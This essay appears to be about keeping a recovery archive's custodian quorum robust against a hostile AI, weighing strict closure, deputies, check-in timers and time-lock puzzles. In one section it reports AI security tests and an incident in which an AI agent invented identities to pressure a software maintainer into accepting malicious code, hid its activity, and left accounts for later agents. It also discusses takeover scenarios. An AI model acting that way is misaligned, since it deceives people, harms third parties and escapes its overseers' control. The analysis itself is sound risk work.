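Counting answers to a summons, as well as routine check-ins, would also help. If four survivors call meetings and the fifth custodian always checks in but never comes, they learn that check-ins don't show that a quorum can meet. The charter could let a failed summons start the default, and a cryptographic scheme called Paralysis Proofs relies on a similar challenge. This would not stop a captured custodian who attends and votes no, or an attacker who can forge check-ins and isolate people, and so choose when the archive appears to have lost its quorum.

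### What AI systems have shown they can do

These attacks assume that a hostile AI can break into networks, deceive or impersonate people, and keep custodians cut off for weeks. The evidence is strong for the first ability and much thinner for the last.

AI systems' measured ability to break into networks grew very quickly during 2026. In February the International AI Safety Report found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. In April the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

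That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

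Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI considers its estimate conservative, describing it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

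Developers can no longer withdraw some of this ability, because it exists in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. NIST tested one of these models, Kimi K3, on AISI's 32-step attack. It finished one attempt in ten and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

The most relevant evidence on deception comes from an accident described in AISI's *Incident Report*. During a cyber test in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity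 to look harmless.

The maintainer refused. Approving code is rather like a custodian's job, so it is somewhat reassuring that a careful person stopped the attempt. But AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases, and that margin depended more on people's vigilance than on any technical barrier. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so stopping a single agent may not end an attack. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters, and it could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

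These identities did not belong to real people, but an AI forging a custodian's check-ins would have to imitate a particular person, perhaps to people who know that person well. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* says the report found growing concern about deepfakes, which are convincing artificial recordings or images of real people. That is a reason to distrust check-ins by voice or video, but it does not show how long an imitation could fool a colleague who asked questions.

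None of these tests measured whether an AI could isolate people. The results on intrusion are somewhat relevant, since someone who controls a network can presumably shut it down. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. But silencing nine people in different places, on every channel they have, for thirty days would take far more than an attack on an institution's computers, and the custodians could still drive to meet each other.

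| Power that the attack needs | Closest evidence | What remains hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks that custodians use | Two models took over AISI's hardened test network | Doing so reliably against capable human defenders |
| Winning an approval by deception | An agent pressed a real maintainer, who refused | Deceiving enough vetted custodians to make a quorum |
| Forging a known custodian's check-ins | Growing concern about deepfakes | Keeping up the imitation for months |
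| Isolating custodians for weeks | Control of a simulated network | Closing every channel, including travel |

The calculation above assumed that the attacker could sustain isolation perfectly. That is cautious and goes well beyond what the evidence supports, but it may still be the right assumption for a charter that has to last for decades, given how much changed between February and December.

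### Perimeter's three conditions

Soviet planners had to decide how to interpret silence from their own leaders. A nuclear strike on Moscow might kill everyone who could order retaliation, but a broken cable could also cut a missile crew off from Moscow. They built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the system. A reserve command post could issue a launch order only if three conditions held.

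The leadership must already have sent a preliminary command. This command connects the links that the missile forces need to carry out a launch order, which they physically cannot do in peacetime. Podvig believes it had to come from a conference call that included the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The reserve post also had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Rockets in flight could then broadcast a launch order to the missile silos.

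Each condition rules out a different innocent explanation. Silence on an ordinary day has no effect, because nobody has sent the preliminary command. A broken cable can cause silence, but it cannot make the ground shake as an explosion would. If the leaders are alive and in contact after an explosion, the decision remains theirs. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported several American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recognised the alarm as false. An alarm like that could not have met Perimeter's conditions by itself, because no explosions would have followed.

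Suppose that the thirty-day example includes a second sign, which appears in 90% of disasters that kill the custodians and which an attacker who has only isolated them can fake 5% of the time. If the sign appears, the products for death and isolation become 0.009 and 0.0005, and the probability of death rises from 49% to about 95%. If the attacker can fake the sign as often as a real disaster produces it, the sign does not help distinguish death from isolation. Requiring the sign also keeps the archive shut in the 10% of real disasters where it never appears. If the charter requires two such signs and they are independent, the archive stays shut in 19% of real disasters.

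Writers on Perimeter broadly agree on the conditions but disagree about whether a machine or people would then order the launch. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a machine that formed and sent the launch order itself, with a small team present only for mechanical procedures. Podvig says the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown. He finds from Soviet documents that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. David Hoffman, writing in West Hawaii Today, says a handful of duty officers would make the decision. A magazine account summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a button.

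It is also unclear whether a crew would have exercised any judgement. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes both views from Hoffman's book. Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button after completing its short checklist. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, saw the crew as a "last layer of sanity" who might refuse because retaliation would by then be pointless.

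These accounts corroborate each other less than their number suggests, because they share a source. Hoffman reports that Yarynich gave Blair key details for the 1993 article, and Podvig cites Yarynich's book for the conditions. A mistake by Yarynich could therefore appear in several accounts, just as a fault in one cable could disable several alarms.

The designers considered something closer to a plain dead-man's switch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes an early plan in which leaders would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and it would launch automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The designers rejected this plan because the stop order might fail. The United States also required a second sign besides silence. According to Blair, American commanders could order retaliation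 if they lost contact with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

An archive could adopt a version of the preliminary command. Custodians who saw a crisis coming could vote, while they could still meet, to arm the default for the next few months. An ordinary outage in a quiet year would then leave the archive shut. But if an attack was detected late, as in July's Hugging Face intrusion, custodians could lose contact before they had armed anything. An attacker might also stage a crisis to get the default armed. Podvig notes that the threshold for the preliminary command was not prohibitively high, because it was not yet a launch order, and custodians might feel the same way about arming a default.

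### Signs of an AI disaster

Nuclear explosions are exceptionally good evidence of an attack because faking them is about as hard as causing them. To trigger Perimeter by deception, an enemy would have had to set off something very like a nuclear weapon on Soviet soil, which would itself have been an attack.

Most evidence of an AI disaster has no such protection. IST proposes seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. Its warning levels rise as these appear outside the laboratory. Level 4 includes cases where three or more occur together or an AI strategically conceals what it is doing. In February 2026 IST wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist", though all seven indicators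 had appeared in some form.

These indicators are meant for early warning, and analysts have to find them in the records of computers that the AI may by then control. A capable attacker could erase them to keep an archive shut, or plant them to get it opened. They would be more useful for arming a default than for opening the archive, since analysts can assess them while they still have computers and colleagues they trust. A charter might, for example, tell the custodians to meet and consider arming the default whenever an outside body declares Level 4.

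Physical failures are harder to fake. People at the site can check for themselves that the power is off, the shops are empty and every radio station is silent, and a forged message cannot produce that evidence across a whole region. A local blackout proves little, because a storm could have caused it. But if power, telephones and payments failed across several countries for weeks, that would be strong evidence that the emergency was real.

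The custodians' silence would not show who was waiting outside the vault. An AI able to cause a wide blackout could cause a real one to get the archive opened. Survivors would need the contents, but the attacker might reach the archive first. The designers of Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, did not have this problem, because a retaliatory missile works the same way regardless of who is near the silo.

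Physical signs would also fail to reveal a quiet takeover. A hostile AI that wanted the archive to stay shut could keep the electricity running. A nuclear explosion would be very hard to hide from a seismometer, but an AI might hold decisive control over the world's computers for some time while daily life went on much as before. If the charter requires a visible catastrophe, the archive will stay shut in that case, even if the custodians are dead.

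The best way to find out why the custodians are silent is probably to send people to look for them. An attacker can fake a dead telephone line much more easily than a body, and a traveller who knows a custodian by sight can settle in one visit a question that was still at even odds after thirty days of waiting. The drafters would have to choose several travellers in advance, because an attacker could deceive or capture one of them, and the journeys might take weeks if transport has failed. But a traveller who finds an isolated custodian can carry back a signed approval or a key share. If enough travellers do so, the archive regains its quorum and does not need a default.

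## Keeping the archive shut until a quorum returns

Under strict closure, survivors may send travellers to find the missing custodians, but the archive stays shut until enough custodians approve opening it. Neither a long silence nor a decision by people at the site can replace the quorum.

### The argument for strict closure

Supporters of this rule can argue that an attacker can keep the custodians from responding, that nobody can undo a wrongful opening, and that an attacker will target any exception to the quorum. Each claim has some truth, but together they make a much stronger case for keeping the archive shut for some of its contents than for others.

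The claim about silence is correct, since in the earlier example waiting longer could not show whether the custodians were dead or isolated. Strict closure also removes one motive for attacking them, because an AI that wants the archive opened gains nothing by killing or isolating custodians if their silence has no effect. It has to get five approvals instead. But even if silence is only weak evidence of an emergency, it is not a reason to think there isn't one. In the same example, opening the archive was still likely enough to help that releasing published software was justified, though releasing signing keys was not.

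Keeping the archive shut preserves the choice to open it later only while five custodians can still return, and people may die in the meantime. Some openings are irreversible, such as one that leaks a signing key. But opening a compartment that holds only public software, on film that a reader cannot overwrite, does little that anyone would need to undo.

The claim about exceptions is partly a matter of logic, because a second way into the archive can't make it harder to force. An attacker can always ignore the exception and target the quorum. If an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing five custodians and a separate 4% chance of abusing the exception, the chance that at least one attempt works is about 5%. An exception with only a 0.1% chance of abuse would add very little risk, so the claim is a reason to make exceptions hard to abuse, and to have none only if that proves impossible.

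An institution's own members can also stretch an exception, even when there is no attacker. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between US employers and unions, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In December 2007 it had four members and expected to lose two within days. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the Board delegated all its powers to a group of three members, because the law lets two members act as the quorum of such a group. The third member's appointment expired three days after the delegation took effect. The other two continued alone for 27 months and decided almost 600 cases.

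The Court ruled five to four that the group lost its delegated powers when it fell below three members. The government's reading would have let the Board meet the legal requirement by including a third member for one minute before that person's term expired. The majority called this "permanent circumvention" of the quorum and added that Congress could have said plainly that two members could run the Board if it had wanted that.

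The ruling supports the fear that an exception will grow. The Board came to rely routinely on a provision that had let two members decide a case when a third stepped aside. But the members stretched it because the law had no rule for their situation. Guards and surviving custodians might improvise in the same way under a charter with no exceptions, at least where only a lock and a rule protect the contents, and after a disaster there may be no court to overrule them. Even if there were, it could not make disclosed secrets secret again, whereas the Supreme Court could reverse what the two members had decided.

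### Blocking the archive without entering it

The main objection to strict closure is that it gives a hostile AI a simple way to prevent anyone from ever using the archive. The AI has to remove n − k + 1 custodians, five of the nine, and does not need to enter the vault or even know where the vault is.

A hostile AI probably has more reason to block most of the archive than to open it. It can get public software elsewhere, and survivors with clean tools threaten its control. The exceptions are signing keys and recovery plans, which an attacker would want.

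Suppose, using invented numbers, that under strict closure an attacker has a 1% chance of forcing a compartment open and a 20% chance of blocking it for good, and that a default-open rule changes these to 10% and 5%. As before, H is the loss from a wrongful opening and B the loss from a wrongful closure. The expected loss is then 0.01H + 0.20B under strict closure and 0.10H + 0.05B under the default-open rule, so closure is better if H is more than about 1.7 times B. For signing keys, where H might be nine times B, the expected losses are 0.29B under closure and 0.95B under the default-open rule. For published software, where H might be a ninth of B, they are about 0.20B and 0.06B. If the attacker is much better at blocking than these figures assume, closure is better for even fewer compartments.

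### How quorums fail without an attacker

Institutions lose quorums even when no hostile AI is involved. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, lost one through a single mistake in autumn 2025. Its members voted for three directors and four officers between October 17 and November 16 (Daily Friend, *Human fumble foxes crypto fiends*, 2025). The voting system encrypted the ballots, and three trustees each held part of the key. The IACR required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. One trustee, Moti Yung, then lost his part (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

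Nobody could decrypt the result, so the IACR voided the election and immediately started another. Yung resigned as a trustee, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results*, and the IACR decided that two of the three keys would be enough in future. heise online's *WTF* describes this as a slight weakening of security. Two trustees can now collude without the third, but another unreadable election is much less likely. If each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a key, the chance of this happening falls from 5.9% to 0.12%.

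The strict rule worked as its designers intended, and the harm it caused was bearable because the voters could vote again. Survivors could not re-create an archive's encrypted contents so easily. The IACR also deliberately lowered its threshold while the people making that decision could still meet, whereas the US House of Representatives has provisional quorums for when too many members cannot attend.

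The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, has been without a quorum for much longer. It has six seats and needs four commissioners for major decisions. According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026), one commissioner resigned in January 2025 to work for the vice president, President Trump removed another a few weeks later, and a third had resigned by the end of April. Three is the fewest departures that can break a quorum of four out of six (n − k + 1). A fourth commissioner left in October, and two remain.

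Since May 2025 the FEC has been unable to open investigations, impose fines, write rules or give candidates formal legal advice. It had closed 180 cases in the previous twelve months. Its enforcement backlog has grown from 154 cases to 307 in a year. Staff can still publish campaign-finance reports and accept complaints, but the remaining commissioners cannot speak for the agency, so one had to answer a letter from two members of Congress in her own name. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer, told CBS News that the standstill had led people who were not worried about getting into trouble to push boundaries more. An attacker who knew that an archive had lost its quorum might likewise take more risks.

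The FEC may soon regain its quorum. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports that a Senate committee advanced two nominees on December 1, 2026. Trump had nominated them in February, ten months after the quorum lapsed. Nearly a third of the waiting cases have come close to the five-year limit for enforcement. If that limit passes first, the new commissioners will have authority to act too late to use it in those cases. An archive's quorum would also return too late if the survivors had already starved, or if the last person able to use the archive's contents had died.

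The NLRB lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. Two of its five seats were already empty, so one departure was enough, whereas a full Board would have had to lose three members. The Senate restored the quorum in December, after almost 11 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Regains Quorum as Senate Confirms Trump Labor Slate* (2025). The new members took office on January 7, 2026. Another confirmation in August brought the Board to four members, according to Mondaq's *Senate Confirms Macy + Prouty To Labor Board* (2026).

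These officials were alive and easy to reach, and their vacancies were public knowledge, but all of this may be false of custodians under attack. The agencies also need a president and a Senate to fill vacancies, whereas an archive's drafters can choose a different system. Vacancies still matter in the same way for an archive, because each seat left empty in quiet times is one fewer that an attacker has to clear to prevent a quorum.

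### The vault that only depositors can empty

Strict closure has worked well at the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a Norwegian store in the Arctic where gene banks keep duplicates of their seeds. The vault held 1,378,238 samples from 131 gene banks at the end of 2025, according to the *Annual Progress Report 2025* from NordGen, the Nordic gene bank that manages the deposits. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021) allows the sealed boxes to go only to the depositor, to its successor in title, or wherever the depositor directs. A depositor can withdraw its seeds at any time by written notice, and the ministry then has a year to return them.

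The International Centre for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) is the only depositor that has needed its seeds back on a large scale. Its headquarters and gene bank were in Aleppo, Syria, where the war escalated in 2012, and by 2015 the gene bank could no longer operate. ICARDA had duplicated about 80% of its collection in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, and in September 2015 it asked for part of this back. The vault's *10 year technical and financial report 2007* (2017) records that ICARDA and the ministry signed a formal agreement, and that 128 boxes containing 38,073 samples left the vault and reached Lebanon and Morocco about two weeks later.

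Further withdrawals in 2017 and 2019 brought the total to 116,484 samples, everything ICARDA had in the vault when it made its first request. The seeds from 2015 and 2017 germinated well, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019), and ICARDA used them to set up new gene banks in both countries. By August 2019 it had put 42,729 samples of fresh seed into the vault.

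The rule held up because ICARDA lost a building but could still act. It had staff elsewhere who could sign a request, and the ministry knew whom it was dealing with. In the archive's terms, the custodian still existed and was in contact throughout, so the case did not test what happens when the custodian is gone.

The agreement covers a depositor that has a successor, but not one that disappears without leaving one. It renews every ten years unless one side objects, and both sides must agree to any amendment, so the boxes could stay on the shelf indefinitely. The ministry may end a deposit on a year's notice if vault or government policy changes, but the agreement names nobody else who could then receive the seeds. Norwegian officials or courts could probably resolve this, since only a door and a contract keep the boxes shut, but they would have no similar way to open an archive whose key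 exists only as shares.

The gap also matters less for seeds than it would for an archive. Depositors normally have to keep a duplicate in another gene bank too, so the boxes in Svalbard should not be the only backup.

### Deputies and successors

A supporter of strict closure can reply that drafters should plan for missing custodians in advance, so that a quorum survives the disaster and nobody needs an exception. The most obvious way is to appoint deputies, and how they hold their shares makes a large difference. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of being reachable in a crisis and a 10% chance of being captured, all independently.

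| Arrangement | Chance that a quorum is reachable | Chance that an attacker captures a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Nine custodians, five needed | 50% | 0.09% |
| The same nine, each with a deputy who holds a copy of the same share | 95% | 1.6% |
| Eighteen custodians with different shares, six needed | 95% | 0.6% |

Giving each deputy a copy of a custodian's share nearly doubles the chance of a quorum, but it also gives the attacker two people to try for every share. Giving all eighteen people different shares works better, because a custodian and deputy with the same share count only once when both can be reached. With different shares, every approval counts, so the drafters can require a sixth without making a quorum less likely. Either arrangement means vetting eighteen people instead of nine.

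A line of succession attaches the role to an office, so that whoever becomes director of a particular library, for example, also becomes a custodian. This works only if someone is able and willing to fill the office, which at the FEC has taken more than a year and a half. A line of succession can also weaken before anyone needs it. Greenwood quotes the FEC's admission that it has increasing difficulty "maintaining lines of succession" as experienced staff leave.

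Drafters should also ask who can remove a custodian. If one official can dismiss several of them, an attacker who deceives that official can keep the archive shut without reaching any custodian. The US Election Assistance Commission, which advises states on running elections, lost all three of its remaining members in July 2026, two by dismissal and one by resignation, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. Custodians appointed by different institutions in different countries are harder to remove together. Dispersal also protects them against a single bomb or epidemic, but it increases the risk of isolation because they depend more on long-distance communication and travel.

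Some powers can safely continue without a quorum if the charter names them. While the NLRB had no quorum, its regional offices kept investigating complaints and holding workplace elections, although nobody could issue final Board decisions. An employer argued that a regional director had no authority to certify an election then. Once its quorum was restored, the Board rejected this argument in *Satellite Healthcare (Santa Rosa) and Service Employees International Union, United Healthcare Workers—West* (2026), relying partly on a 2015 appeals court ruling that authority delegated to regional directors remains effective whatever the Board's membership. The Board had an interest in upholding its own arrangements, but the appeals court did not. Regional directors had a limited task, whereas the two members in *New Process Steel* had claimed all of the Board's powers. An archive's charter could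 similarly let staff keep guarding the site and repairing the building without a quorum, but require one to open the archive.

### Renewing shares while a quorum exists

A custodian's successor needs a share as well as legal authority, because authority alone cannot decrypt the archive. If the dealer destroyed the original key after splitting it, only a quorum of existing shareholders can make a new share. In the earlier two-of-three example, the secret was 5, the line was y = 5 + 3x, counting modulo 11, and the first two custodians held the heights 8 and 0. Together they can work out the line and calculate its height at x = 4, which is 6, for a newcomer. Neither can do this alone, because every height from 0 to 10 is still possible at that point. Likewise, if the quorum is five and only four custodians survive, they can appoint a fifth but cannot make a share for that person.

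Renewal therefore has to happen early. Suppose each of nine custodians has a 5% chance each year of dying or dropping out and taking their share with them. If nobody replaces them, the chance that fewer than five remain after ten years is 27%. The chance that exactly five remain, so that an attacker has to remove only one, is another 25%. If the custodians instead replace every loss at the end of each year, the chance of losing five within any one year is below 0.01%, as long as the losses are independent.

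The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's naming system, has run a similar arrangement since 2010. It looks after the key at the top of a chain of digital signatures that computers use to check whether the system's answers are genuine. Secure machines at two American sites hold the key. In case ICANN loses those machines, seven recovery key shareholders in different countries each keep a smartcard with a share of a second key, which decrypts the backup. Any five shares are enough to reconstruct that second key.

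Each shareholder has to confirm once a year that they still have the card, for instance by sending a photograph of it beside that day's newspaper. An annual check can leave a loss unnoticed for almost a year. A photograph is also weaker evidence now than it was in 2010, because an image generator could produce one. A visit from someone who inspects the card would be more reliable, but a recovery archive would have to arrange this without revealing its custodians' addresses.

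One of the seven was Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who had discovered a serious flaw in the naming system. He died in April 2021. The other six could still have recovered the key, but two more losses would have made recovery impossible, whereas before his death it would have taken three.

When a shareholder dies or can no longer serve, the obvious remedy is to appoint a replacement and issue new shares. While ICANN's machines work, they still hold the main key, so ICANN can in principle make a fresh backup and divide a new recovery key without help from the old shareholders. (The people who attend its routine key ceremonies are a separate group, whose safe deposit boxes it can drill open if necessary.) If the machines are gone, ICANN needs five of the old shareholders before it can issue new shares.

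Once the dealer destroys the key to an archive under strict closure, replacing a lost share requires five custodians who can still take part. An attacker who removes five of the nine between one renewal and the next leaves four people who can neither open the archive nor appoint anyone who can. The drafters could keep a complete copy of the key in a machine of their own so that they could always replace lost shares, but whoever controlled that machine could then open the archive without asking any custodian.

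## Timers that open the archive when check-ins stop

A timer would give those four survivors access. The custodians check in at fixed intervals, and if too few do so for long enough, the archive opens without a quorum.

### Designing the check-in

Suppose each of the nine custodians has to check in once a month. The charter must say how many check-ins keep the archive shut. If one is enough, an attacker who captures a single custodian can keep the archive shut after the other eight have died. If the charter requires all nine, one death starts the timer. In general, if there are n custodians and r check-ins reset the timer, an attacker must supply r check-ins to keep the archive shut, or silence n − r + 1 custodians to let the timer run. The natural choice for r is five, the same as the quorum, because the timer then runs only when fewer than five custodians check in, which suggests that no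 quorum could form.

A check-in should also show that the custodian still has a working share. ICANN's photograph of a smartcard does not show this, since the card may have failed. Wang and Palanisamy describe a better test in *PR-TDR*, a design for releasing data on a set date. An auditor sends every shareholder a request, and each replies with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the holder has the right share without revealing anything about it. Once a quorum of valid proofs arrives, the auditor knows that the key is recoverable. An archive's auditor should put a new random number in each request and require the proof to use it, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.

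The proof does not show whether it came from a willing custodian, a custodian under threat, or a thief with the share. *Ensuring Your Second Life with Bitcoin*, an essay on protecting the money of people who choose to be frozen after death, notes that no proof-of-life protocol can yet release a cryptographic lock. Forged check-ins therefore remain a danger even if the mathematics is sound.

Next the drafters choose how many misses to allow. If the archive opens after three silent months in a row, survivors wait about 90 days when disaster strikes the day after a check-in and about 60 when it strikes the day before one. If a single month with five check-ins resets the count, an attacker who wants the archive shut has to supply them only once every three months. Opening after any three silent months out of five would force the attacker to supply them much more often, but would also let scattered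 outages open the archive.

Most missed check-ins will be accidental, so each missed month should alert the custodians by several routes and also alert people who can go and look for them. When the time runs out, a timer on an ordinary vault can release the bolt. An encrypted archive is harder because the timer has to release a key, which somebody must already have stored in a sealed device, a puzzle or a set of extra shares.

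The drafters must also decide whom to tell about the opening date. A broadcast could reach many survivors, but it would also reach the attacker, and after a bad enough disaster there may be no broadcasts. People near the site could instead keep the rule on paper and work out the date themselves, though an attacker who knows the rule can work it out too.

### How long to wait

Suppose ordinary causes such as storms, illness and broken equipment leave too few check-ins in 2% of months. If the months are independent, the chance that three given months in a row all fall short is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.000008. Ten years contain 118 such runs of three months, so the chance that the timer expires by accident in that time is about 0.09%.

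In practice, one silent month makes the next more likely, because whatever kept the custodians from checking in may persist. Suppose 2% of months are silent, as before, but each silent month has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The chance that three given consecutive months are all silent is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is 625 times the chance if months were independent. The chance of an accidental expiry within ten years rises to about 26%.

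On these assumptions, each month added to the timer roughly halves the risk of an accidental expiry once that risk is small, but it also makes survivors of a real disaster wait another month. To compare the two effects, suppose there is a 2% chance per decade of a disaster that destroys the quorum, and that each month of waiting then causes survivors a loss of 10 units. The table gives the expected loss over ten years, in these invented units, for contents where a wrongful opening causes a loss of 5 units, such as published software, and for contents where it causes a loss of 50, such as clean computers.

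| Timer | Chance of accidental expiry in ten years | Expected loss if a wrongful opening costs 5 | Expected loss if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 1.9 | 13.5 |
| 5 months | 7% | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 9 months | 0.4% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 0.05% | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The best timer is five months for the less harmful kind of wrongful opening and nine months for the kind that does ten times as much harm. The difference is only about four months because the risk of a wrongful opening falls so fast as the timer gets longer. If waiting were ten times as harmful, the best timer for the clean computers would drop from nine months to five.

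Even five months is much longer than the few days of digital outage that Gruetzemacher expects supply chains to withstand. An archive on a timer this long could help people rebuild after a collapse, but it would open too late to prevent one.

### A clock at the site

The simplest timer is a mechanical or electronic clock kept at the archive with no network connection, so a hostile AI could not change it remotely. The clock needs winding or power, and the lock must still work when the time runs out. An ordinary quartz clock is accurate enough, since it drifts by only minutes a year.

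An isolated clock is hard to reset, because receiving check-ins through a network would end its isolation. Somebody has to carry them in instead, perhaps a guard who checks five proofs on a separate machine and then resets the clock by hand. If an attacker stops the guard, the clock runs out even though all nine custodians are alive and in touch.

Drafters also have to choose what happens when the timer fails. A bolt that opens when the power goes off lets in anyone who cuts the power, but a bolt that needs power to move would keep the survivors out after the same cut.

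### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle delays opening with a calculation instead of a clock. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) presents one that takes a fixed number of steps, each of which needs the result of the step before. Adding more computers therefore hardly shortens the calculation, but using a faster one does.

The maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get a modulus n, and picks a starting number a. The solver squares a, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, squares that remainder, and continues this way for t squarings in total. The final remainder is a^(2^t) modulo n. The maker adds this remainder to the archive's key and publishes the sum, so anyone who completes the squarings can subtract the remainder and recover the key. The maker sets t = T × S for a delay of T seconds on a machine that does S squarings a second.

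The maker can skip the squarings by using the primes. Take p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77, with a = 2 and t = 6. The solver squares repeatedly modulo 77 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker can reduce the exponent, 2^6 = 64, modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. This leaves 4, and 2^4 is 16. In a real puzzle this shortcut replaces trillions of squarings with a few thousand multiplications. The maker then destroys p and q, and anyone else who wants the shortcut has to factor n.

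A time-lock puzzle can delay the opening of the archive, but it cannot respond to a custodian's death. *Time-lock encryption* says it is hard to see how mathematics could be used to detect an assassination, so cryptographers instead seek a message that nobody can read before a certain date. A check-in cannot reset a puzzle that somebody has already copied. Custodians could change the archive's key and make a new puzzle every month, but an old puzzle would still open an old copy of the encrypted contents. They could also keep the puzzle locked up at the site and have a computer start solving it only when check-ins stop.

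A time-lock puzzle's delay runs only while a computer is working on the puzzle. Rivest and colleagues point out that if nobody starts solving a ten-year puzzle for five years, the answer comes about fifteen years after the puzzle was made. Survivors who need a year to find a computer will get the answer a year later, while an attacker who copied the puzzle earlier can start solving it before they do.

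Survivors also need a computer they can trust, though they may have come to the archive to get one. If they use a compromised machine, the attacker can read the key as soon as they do. The machine has to run for months, and one wrong squaring spoils every result after it, so they must save and check their progress. Drafters could leave a clean computer and a power supply outside the locked compartment, but an attacker could also reach them more easily there. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles were probably best suited to delays of less than a month.

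### How LCS35 fell early

It is hard to predict how fast someone will solve a puzzle. In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science sealed a time capsule for 35 years, to be opened when someone solved a puzzle called LCS35. Rivest (2019) records in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* that Bernard Fabrot solved it on April 15, 2019, after three years and three months of computing. Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, used a single processor core. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), the puzzle took roughly 80 trillion squarings and was solved 15 years earlier than MIT's scientists had expected.

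A second team finished on May 10, 2019, after only two months. It used an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for a particular task. The chip averaged about 15 million squarings a second, some 20 times the rate of Fabrot's computer, which averaged about 780,000. Both solved the same puzzle within a month of each other, so decades of progress in hardware do not explain the difference in speed.

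If drafters want a 90-day delay and set the puzzle for an ordinary processor like Fabrot's, an attacker with the special chip would finish in under five days. If they set it for the special chip, survivors with an ordinary processor would need almost five years. The drafters could store a fast chip for the survivors, but an attacker might still build a faster one.

Rivest has since issued a new puzzle that should take at least 15 years to solve. In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he remarked how hard it is to predict how technology will change over decades.

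### Networks that release shares on a date

Outside parties can keep the time instead. Rivest and colleagues propose agents who each publish a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour. The dealer splits the archive's key into shares and asks each agent to encrypt one share with the secret it will publish on a chosen date. The agents need not store anything for the dealer. When the date comes, they publish as usual, and anyone can then decrypt the shares. A threshold protects against lost and dishonest agents, as it does with custodians. An agent's task is simple enough for a small tamper-proof device.

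These agents publish the same secrets for everybody, so they cannot postpone the release date for one archive whose custodians have checked in. Holders who keep the archive's own shares could wait until check-ins stop before releasing them, but they would then have to judge whether the custodians had checked in. This makes them a second group of custodians with its own threshold, and an attacker can try to force or block their release of the shares.

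Newer designs run on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. In Wang and Palanisamy's system, members publish part of a key in each period, and a program on the blockchain combines the parts. A member who loses a share can rebuild it with help from the others. The system requires an honest majority. In *Send Message to the Future?*, Li, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) argue that holders give a more accurate release time than puzzles do if the holders are honest and active. Their design allows for paying holders to behave.

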